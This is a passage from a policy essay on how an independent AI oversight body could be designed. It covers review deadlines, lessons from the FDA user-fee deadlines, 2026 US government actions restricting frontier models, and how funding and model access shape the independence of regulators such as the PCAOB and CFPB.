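A deadline can distort decisions even when a missed deadline counts as a refusal. Carpenter and colleagues point out that missed deadlines are easy to see, and politicians can quickly punish an agency for them by cutting its budget. A bad approval may take years to be discovered, if it ever is. An agency under pressure therefore has a reason to finish on time and accept a higher risk of error. In the blocking-threshold model, the penalty for lateness adds to K, the body's own loss, when the alternative to approval is testing past the deadline.

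### The bargain over drug fees

By the 1980s critics were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve drugs, including drugs for AIDS. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide most applications within a fixed time.

The FDA promises to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods now start only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA can add three months if the company sends major new data. A refusal counts as a decision, so the FDA can meet its goal without approving the drugs it reviews.

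No law compels the FDA to meet these goals, but if it kept missing them, it would risk losing the industry fees that help pay its reviewers. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry before each renewal. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. According to the agency's fact sheets from the early 2020s, the industry paid for about two-thirds of its whole human-drugs programme, which also covers generic medicines.

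The bargain made reviews faster. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines also affected safety in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that after the 1992 law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were about 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very uncertain because few drugs had such problems.

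The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study compared the normal case with a few exceptions.

Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had also missed many. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The gap had been wider in the original figures, which were 14% and 3%. At the 5% rate, about 4 of the 88 drugs would have had severe problems instead of about 13. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data count as approved near a deadline, so Carpenter and the FDA evidently classified approvals differently.

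A more serious objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so those approved near the deadline may be riskier to begin with and would cause more problems however long the FDA took. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this in their 2012 study by matching similar drugs, and again found more safety problems after approvals just before a deadline. They also examined meetings of the FDA's outside advisers, and the results suggested that deadlines do the most harm to the last stages of review, when officials settle label warnings and plan how to manage known risks.

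Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study for the agency, so he was defending his employer's record, though that does not make the reanalysis wrong.

A separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017), later found a similar pattern in 222 newer drugs and biological products, which the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had about 1.9 times as many later safety events as the others. But products with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews. Some of the products with short reviews were probably easy cases, but the result still suggests that an approaching deadline may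 be more dangerous than a short review.

Faster approval also saves lives. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, warns that strict standards may deprive patients of useful treatments now and discourage companies from developing new ones. In a 2008 study of the user-fee laws, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years, but counted only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

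On these figures, the bargain was worth making. But it combined more reviewers with stricter deadlines, and the estimate cannot separate their effects. An AI oversight body could take the extra staff without making its budget depend on meeting deadlines. It could also publish the serious problems it missed alongside its record on deadlines, so that its errors would be nearly as visible as its delays.

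### The executive order of June 2026

The American government set a timetable for reviewing AI models before it had an AI regulator. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to show the government certain models early. He had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The 30-day limit looks like a compromise between the other two figures rather than an estimate of how long the tests take.

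The order's wording gives developers most of the control over the timing of the review. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* quotes the clause, under which the government may have access for "up to 30 days before developers plan to release the models" to other trusted partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. The developer also plans the partner release date from which officials count back. A later public launch might leave more time for testing, but the order does not promise access during that time.

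Developers do not need an answer from the government before releasing a model, so its silence has no legal effect. President Trump's executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order's review scheme covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would apparently fall outside the scheme. Agencies had until 1 August to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

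Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down" and thought that a purely voluntary system would endanger banks and national security. Bessent replied that the only change from the earlier draft was a tighter deadline for setting up an office to coordinate software repairs, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). But BGR's comparison of the two texts lists the shorter access period as a notable change. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for BGR, said that companies still feared the voluntary system would later become compulsory.

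### The interventions of summer 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted access to two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A directive received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June told the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect at once and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

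According to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026), the Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the action as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American export law exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review, so officials could order a recall without holding a hearing or setting a date to reconsider it.

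Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that this method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness in its safeguards, no developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

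Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor. Since the government gave its evidence only verbally, outsiders cannot easily check the company's account. This is a good reason to require an oversight body to put its evidence in writing, even if some of it must stay secret.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). None of these conditions is a measurable test for a model. Lutnick could also reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed, and Anthropic did not learn exactly what might lead him to do so. Anthropic also promised certain government partners more early access to future models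 (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to a request. The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor receive such an order. It limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted, and released the model publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, Axios reported. Altman complained that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". According to Eastland and Cook, both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified.

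These cases show that a government can delay a release without a regulator or a review timetable, but such a delay is hard to distinguish from favouritism or political pressure. A better law would require the oversight body to state its reasons for a delay order and what the developer must do to end the delay. The order would expire after a few weeks unless the body renewed it.

Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would measure how much a method adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many capabilities it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale could make decisions more predictable, but the oversight body should still choose the score that justifies a delay, because otherwise developers would set the standard for their own recalls.

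### Whether 30 days is enough

Hassabis's plan also allows at most 30 days for testing, which is long compared with the gap between models. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days later. Between July and October 2026 it released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, roughly six weeks apart on average.

If five developers each submitted a model every eight weeks, the body would receive about 32 models a year. If it had 30 days to test each one, it would usually have two or three under test at once. With 90 days, it would have about eight, and a developer's next model would often arrive before the body had finished testing the previous one.

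Thirty days is short compared with some evaluations. Anthropic says that government testers, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours over several weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

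A month is probably enough for automated tests and a determined attempt to break the safeguards, if the testers have their tools ready. It is too short for many experiments in which people try to do laboratory work with a model's help. An oversight body could begin those slower tests on an earlier version during training and use the last 30 days to check what has changed. The body would learn more without delaying every release, but developers would have to give it access well before they set a launch date.

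### One case under three rules

Suppose a developer tells the oversight body on day 0 that it will release a model on day 30. It lets the body use the ordinary version immediately, but does not supply the version without safeguards until day 18. The body needs that version for a 21-day test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, so it cannot finish until day 39.

All the numbers here are invented. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw. A flawed model has a 21% chance of causing serious harm and a sound one has a 1% chance, so the average chance is 3%. The public would lose 1,000 from the harm, and it loses 0.5 in benefits for each day of delay after day 30. The test always detects the flaw, and a 30-day repair makes a flawed model as safe as a sound one.

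- **Approval by default:** The developer may release the model on day 30 unless the body has shown that it is dangerous. The test is unfinished, so the body cannot show this.
- **Refusal by default:** The developer must wait for the body's approval, however long it takes.
- **A clock that stops:** The body has 30 days to decide, but they count only once it has complete access. The clock starts on day 18 and runs out on day 48.

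| Rule | When the body answers | Expected harm | Benefits lost through delay | Total public loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by default | No answer by day 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Refusal by default, prompt body | Day 39 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Refusal by default, slow body | Day 99 | 10 | 36 | 46 |
| A clock that stops, body uses all its time | Day 48 | 10 | 10.5 | 20.5 |

Approval by default rewards the developer for withholding access, since it can launch on time with less scrutiny. Refusal by default removes that reward but relies on the body to decide promptly. If the body waits more than 28 days after finishing its test, the public does worse than under approval by default. A body that fears blame for accidents but not for delays might easily wait that long.

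Stopping the review clock while the developer withholds access is the best protection against both problems. Each day of withholding can delay the developer's own launch, while the body still has a limited time to decide. If the developer had supplied everything on day 0, the test would have ended on day 21 and a sound model could have been released on schedule.

The body could abuse this rule by asking for one more document whenever it wanted more time. The law should therefore list what complete access includes and give the body a few days to say what is missing. American merger law has a similar arrangement. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies generally have to supply it and then wait another 30 days. After that they can merge unless the government goes to court.

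The law also has to say what happens if a paused review period resumes and then expires without a decision. Automatic approval is reasonable for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, because the body can restrict the model later if it finds a problem, and the events of June showed how quickly a company can switch a model off. Automatic refusal is safer for a very capable open model, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded it.

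### Slowing the whole industry

A review timetable delays one model at a time, so a developer that waits for its own test may lose ground to one that has already passed. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, which would deal with this problem in a way that separate reviews cannot.

In the race model, a voluntary agreement might fail because a team can gain by breaking it. In the two-team example, if one team keeps to an agreement on complete safety, the other can raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by cutting its precautions a little. An agreement therefore needs some way to detect and punish cheating.

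A private agreement that could delay a release would be especially vulnerable under competition law. American courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects, and a safety motive does not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

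Competition lawyers also have reason to distrust companies that want to slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had colluded for years to delay equipment that reduced exhaust fumes. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise use safety meetings to delay expensive safeguards, or to discuss prices and launch dates.

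Congress could pass an exemption for agreements that a government agency approves and supervises. The government did something similar in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials had to approve the arrangement and monitor the companies' meetings.

Even a lawful slowdown might lack legitimacy. It would affect patients waiting for new treatments, workers whose jobs are at risk and countries with no seat on the board. It would also affect developers unequally. If it began the day after one company's launch, that company would have the best model on the market until the slowdown ended. Hassabis's independent directors might resist this kind of favouritism, but voters could not remove them if they failed.

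It would be better for the standards body to recommend a slowdown and for a public agency with authority from Congress to order it. The law could specify the danger signs in advance, apply the order to every developer above the same capability threshold, and require a vote in Congress to extend it beyond a few months. A government that wanted to win a race with China might still ignore the recommendation. The standards body should be required to publish it, with secret details removed, so that the government would have to defend a refusal in public.

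## Funding the body and securing its access to models

An oversight body that can legally delay a release still needs money to pay its evaluators and access to the models. Others can take away either without changing the body's legal powers. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technology and cost about $20 million a year. The office closed, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

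### Six sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it | How fast | What raises the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature | Within a year, or at once if lawmakers miss a budget deadline | Political support |
| Fee per review | Developers, by submitting fewer models | By the next release | More submissions |
| Levy | The legislature, or the agency that approves the budget | Usually a year or more | Growth of the industry if the law fixes a rate, but not if it fixes a total |
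| Voluntary contributions | Each contributor | At the next payment | Contributors' goodwill |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the donor has paid | Only as fast as investments lose value | Rising markets |
| Fines | Courts, and the body itself if it fines less | Case by case | More violations |

Developers cannot withhold money from an oversight body that is funded by taxes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) compares tests of frontier models to the measurement standards that governments already maintain. It argues that public institutes should run the tests and that the law should protect them from the companies whose models they examine. But a legislature that votes on an institute's budget every year can refuse to fund it or fail to vote at all. In October and November 2025, American lawmakers failed to agree on spending for 43 days, and agencies that relied on the vote suspended much of their work.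 During a shutdown of that length, a developer could offer a model for the full 30 days allowed by the June 2026 executive order and release it before the testers came back.

Charging a fee for each review brings in money as the work arrives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies pay a compulsory evaluation fee based on the expected workload and the complexity of each assessment. They could not choose their evaluator or influence the result. The argument for charging developers is that they know more than anyone about the risks they create, but may spend too little on understanding them.

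A body that depends on such fees would lose income in an industry-wide slowdown. At the 32 reviews a year estimated earlier and a hypothetical fee of $3 million each, a six-month pause would cost the body $48 million, giving it a financial reason not to recommend one.

A levy set as a percentage of developers' revenue gives the oversight body's managers some reason to want the industry to grow. At a rate of 0.1%, a delay that costs a developer $2 billion in sales costs the body only $2 million, but the body's income would double whenever the industry's revenue did. If the law instead fixes the total and divides it among developers, the body's income does not rise with the industry's revenue.

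Revenue is a fairly easy basis for dividing the total, since auditors already check it. However, a company like Google could argue about how much of its revenue comes from AI, and a revenue levy would leave out a developer that keeps its best model for its own research. A levy based on computing power would include that developer, but the body would have to rely on developers' reports of their training runs or find a way to check them. Neither levy would be a heavy burden, since $100 million is less than 0.1% of the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

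Most organisations that assess AI today lack this protection. They depend on philanthropy and payments from developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also warns that there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) tries to make voluntary funding safer. It proposes a small body that would publicly judge whether laboratories had named a person who could stop their work and shown that the stop worked. Participating laboratories and large investors would pay into a pooled account that a third party administers, and would commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgement. This commitment would protect the first harsh judgements, but once it ended, the body would have to ask the laboratories it had criticised to renew it.

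An endowment is the hardest source of funding to cut. It is also expensive, since a body that spends 4% of its capital a year needs $2.5 billion to spend $100 million. The trustees would have to avoid an ordinary portfolio of American shares, which contains a lot of Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. And if the body did its work badly, nobody could push it to improve by threatening to cut its budget.

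Fines are the worst source of funding for a body meant to prevent accidents, because it earns nothing from the accidents it prevents. Congress kept fines out of the operating budgets of two financial overseers whose funding is otherwise unusually well protected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must spend the penalties it collects on scholarships for accounting students, according to PolicyRisk's *§7219 Funding*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau puts its fines into a separate fund for victims, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §5497*.

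### The fee that pays for audit inspections

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from the listed companies, not from the audit firms. An audit firm that fails an inspection therefore cannot retaliate by withholding a large payment.

The cost is also spread across many companies. The board notified more than 8,500 companies when it announced its first fees, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Almost two-thirds owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 paid 87% of the total.

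Each company pays in proportion to its share of the stock market's total value. The fees cannot raise more than the board's approved budget, so rising share prices do not increase the board's income. A company that pays late owes 6% interest, according to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. More seriously, its auditor cannot sign a clean opinion on its accounts while the fee is overdue. Listed companies badly need that opinion, so few would risk losing it over a modest bill. The rule has three narrow exceptions, including one for a company that has asked the board to correct its bill.

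These rules protect the board from the industry but not from the government. The SEC must approve the board's budget every year. For 2026 it approved $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's salary by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The board had proposed cutting salaries by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 and that the fee would drop by 18.4%, to $306 million.

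There was a reasonable case for some of this. The chair had been earning more than $670,000 a year, and a body with a guaranteed income has little reason to be thrifty. But King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) also quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins describing his agency's oversight, including its control of the budget, as "a crucial check on the considerable authority that the Board holds over audit firms", and he mentioned the risk of excessive burdens. An official who thinks inspections are too strict can therefore use the budget to make them less so.

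General budget politics also affected the board. By law, its fees are not public money, but the White House budget office applied an automatic federal spending cut of 5.7%, which held back $20.6 million. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) adds that the lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 delayed the agency's formal comments on the board's budget. A levy meant to be independent of the yearly budget needs an explicit exemption from such cuts.

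An AI oversight body could keep its funding separate from the companies it oversees by charging large business users of AI instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this as one possible alternative, for users in regulated or high-stakes sectors. Charging users would spread the cost over thousands of payers. One objection is that developers should pay because they create the risk and profit from it. But developers would probably pass part of a levy on to their customers anyway, and the body's independence depends more on who could stop paying than on who bears the cost.

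### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress went further when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount that the bureau's director considers "reasonably necessary", up to a legal cap. The bureau therefore does not need an annual vote by Congress or any payment from the banks it supervises.

Trade associations for payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was unconstitutional because it escaped Congress's control of public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The Constitution requires only a law that names a source of money and a purpose, according to the ruling in Justia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the first Congress had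 let the Post Office and the Customs Service fund themselves from their own revenue indefinitely. Congress could therefore probably give an AI agency a permanent source of money.

Less than a year later, in February 2025, President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, also became the bureau's acting director. He told the Federal Reserve that he would request no money for the next quarter, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that in July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. That limited the bureau to $445 million, compared with $785.4 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

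In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not request any more money. The bureau's funding has to come from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, which the department took to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. On 30 December Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading as "an unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Fortune (2025) reported. Vought then requested $145 million for the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*.

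A second judge reached the same conclusion in March 2026. He thought the government's reading would expose the bureau to "intermittent defunding" whenever the Federal Reserve's finances changed. In May the bureau appealed his order, which required it to keep requesting its own money (Kaplinsky, *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila’s Funding Decision To The Ninth Circuit*, 2026). In September a third court ruled that the refusal to request money also violated the constitutional separation of powers (Legal 500, *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds*, 2026).

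Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the government's reading. It argues that "earnings" cannot include revenue that the Federal Reserve needs for its expenses, and that Jackson's reading creates a constitutional problem of its own. Congress could have avoided the dispute by writing "revenue" or naming a sum.

The courts kept some funding in place, but the bureau did much less with it. Its staff fell by 39% between January 2025 and July 2026, from 1,748 to 1,069. It closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. These figures come from a December 2026 GAO report, as quoted in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* by Popular Information, a newsletter that is very hostile to the changes. The bureau's own report supports the general picture, showing that it began one public enforcement action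 in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*.

In July 2026, Vought told a House committee that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked Congress to restrict its money and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*. An elected president is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and many Republicans had long considered this one too aggressive. But Congress had designed the funding to protect the bureau from hostile outsiders, and the design depended on the director wanting the money.

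An AI body's founding law should therefore set a minimum as well as a maximum for its funding, and the money should arrive automatically unless the body's whole board votes for less. A minimum would keep evaluators in their jobs, though it could not make a hostile director give them work.

### One large payer under three arrangements

The dependency ratio, the share of a body's income that comes from its largest payer, is easy to calculate but can mislead.

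Suppose five developers fund the body's $100 million budget in proportion to their revenue. The largest pays $45 million in even instalments over the year, so the dependency ratio is 45%. On 1 July of the first year, the body blocks this developer's new model, and the developer withholds as much money as the rules allow.

To turn the loss into a blocking threshold, let the possible harm, H, be 1,000 and the benefit of an early release, B, be 20, as in the earlier examples. Assume the body's managers value a full year's income at 300 units and care only about the next 12 months. Each million dollars at risk then adds 3 units to K, the body's own loss from blocking.

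| Arrangement | Dependency ratio | Withheld in the next 12 months | Withheld by the end of year three | K | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary payments | 45% | $45 million | $112.5 million | 135 | 15.5% |
| Commitment renewed every January | 45% | $22.5 million | $90 million | 67.5 | 8.75% |
| Amount fixed by statute for three years | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The body would allow a release with a 15% chance of causing serious harm if it relied on voluntary payments, but under a statutory levy it would block any release with more than a 2% chance, even though the same company pays the same share in both cases.

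Capping any one developer's share at 25% would help less. If payments stayed voluntary, the cap would lower the threshold only from 15.5% to 9.5%, and the four smaller developers would have to pay $20 million more between them.

The statutory protection also weakens as the levy nears its end. If the body blocks the model on 1 July of the third year and lawmakers have not renewed the levy, $22.5 million is at risk over the next 12 months and the threshold returns to 8.75%. Lawmakers could prevent this by extending the levy by a year every January, so that the body always has at least two years of secure income.

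A large payer can still lobby for a smaller levy when the law comes up for renewal, or before. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost almost half of its permitted budget in a single vote. But when a statute sets the levy, the legislature has the power to cut funding, rather than the developer. Cutting it that way is slower and more public, and the developers' opponents can also vote.

### Access as a second budget

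An AI overseer needs access to developers' models as well as money. METR does not charge companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. On paper, none of its income depends on a developer it evaluates. But if OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could not test OpenAI's next model before release, however much money it had. A body can replace a lost donor, but only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues write that an independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only "what it is allowed to see".

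There are a few documented cases of developers limiting access:

- **Little access before release:** At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that the UK institute had received little of the promised access, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it.
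- **Access after release:** TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public that March.
- **Conditions on publication:** When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this and said that it applied to none of its other published reports.

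None of these cases proves bad faith. In early 2024 the UK institute was a few months old, and a developer might reasonably have hesitated to give a new organisation an unreleased model. OpenAI had shared confidential information with METR and had reason to protect it. But these are only the cases that became public. Confidentiality agreements make it hard for evaluators to complain, and even without such an agreement, an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to keep quiet. In the blocking-threshold model, this is another part of K.

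Computing power is a similar problem. A government can buy a supercomputer, and Britain has given its institute priority access to some very large ones. These machines help with open models and with developing tests, but they are much less useful for closed models, because developers seldom let anyone else hold a copy of the parameters. Evaluators then have to send their questions to the developer's servers, where the company may be able to limit how many they send and read them to learn what a supposedly secret test contains. An oversight body should at least pay the normal price for this computing, so that it doesn't depend on free access the developer could withdraw, and the law should forbid the developer to read the test questions or train on them.

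Experts are the third resource that developers control. Few specialists can judge whether a model's answer would help a chemist or deceive a banker, and developers hire many of them to train and test models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that public institutes run their own programmes to find and pay these specialists, and suggests that even today's high rates may be below what their work is worth to society. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers lend engineers to build shared testing tools. This would be a quick start, but a company could recall its engineers at any time, so the body should be able to maintain the tools without them.

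### What the European Commission can demand

The UK institute needs developers' consent to access their models, and a company that refuses breaks no law. The European Commission has had enforceable powers to demand access since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission can first require information, stating why it needs it and when it is due. A provider that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the Commission can demand access to the model itself, through the ordinary interface for software developers or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can also demand access to investigate a risk that might affect the whole EU market, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

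The known requests so far concern the first step. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 providers about their security and copyright practices, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that these were requests for information and that the Commission announced no findings against anyone. The focus on security matched a prediction in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026), written just before the powers took effect, that the office would probably begin with safety and security problems common to all providers.

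The EU AI Office was sensible to write to all the main providers at once, because no company could say the office had singled it out, and the office can compare the answers. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff to read them, roughly one for each company. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the organisation Pour Demain found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

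Most of the law's duties apply to models that a provider puts on the European market, so a company can probably deny the office access to a model it uses only internally. Because a provider needs no approval before release, the office may get access only when the public does. Companies can also avoid the rules by not releasing models in the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its models there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

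Voluntary access has some advantages over access required by law. Engineers who trust an evaluator may explain things that a lawyer would leave out of a formal reply, and the UK institute has examined several important models before release without any power to demand them. But it could lose that access after a single finding that a developer resented. It would probably be better to keep the informal cooperation and also give the institute a legal right to access that it seldom has to use.

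### Binding money to access

Nguyen and colleagues want each developer to sign a single agreement to provide several years of funding and access to its models, including internal ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A company can plausibly blame a busy release schedule for giving the body a model late, but it would find it harder to explain breaking a published contract.

If one agreement covers both funding and model access, a developer that left would take away both, so the body would have more to lose by offending it. The agreement makes leaving less likely but more damaging, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

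The audit board's rule on overdue fees works because a company needs a clean audit opinion and cannot get one until it pays. An AI law that stopped the review clock when a developer withheld access could similarly stop it when fees were unpaid. This would work only where the developer had to pass a review before selling the model, so it could not be used in a voluntary scheme.

Security is the most reasonable ground for refusing access, since a spy could steal any extra copy of a model. Evaluators could work in the developer's offices rather than receive a copy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to allow. The law would then have to guarantee their right to be there, because otherwise the company could end an inconvenient evaluation by cancelling their passes.

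### Industry money and the writing of standards

Nguyen and colleagues would also keep developers' money out of standard-setting altogether, and their concern is realistic. In early 2001 the trustees of the international accounting standards board asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's lead auditor wrote in an email, which a Senate subcommittee later released, that an Enron executive wanted to know whether such a gift would bring formal or informal access to the board's process.

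But American accounting also shows that a standard-setter can take money from the companies that use its rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) once relied partly on voluntary contributions. The 2002 law that created the audit board also gave FASB a compulsory fee. The SEC reviews the amount each year and found the 2026 fee fair and reasonable, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026).

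A dispute over share options allows a rough comparison of FASB before and after its funding changed. In 1993 it proposed that companies count the options they gave employees as an expense, which would have lowered the reported profits of many technology companies. They protested, the Senate passed a resolution against the idea by 88 votes to 9, and FASB dropped the requirement. In 2004, when it was funded by a compulsory fee, FASB adopted the rule even though the House had voted 312 to 111 to block most of it. The new funding doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Enron scandal had made lenient accounting much less popular. In both cases, much of the pressure came through Congress, and a fee could not have prevented that.

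A ban on all industry money is therefore probably stricter than necessary if payment is compulsory and a public agency checks the total. It makes much more sense while payment is voluntary, as it would be for the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

The ban would also be hard to apply, because few funders in this field are neutral. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind one of the largest funders of AI safety research and was an early investor in Anthropic. A standards body that refused money from developers but took a grant from such a donor would still have to explain the donor's investments.

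## Appointing, removing and employing the people who decide

Even if an oversight body has secure funding and guaranteed access, its decision-makers may face pressure from whoever appoints them, can dismiss them or might hire them next. A government that wants them to resist pressure has to give up some of its own control over them. Economists have explained why a government might do this, mostly by studying central banks.

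### Why a government would tie its own hands

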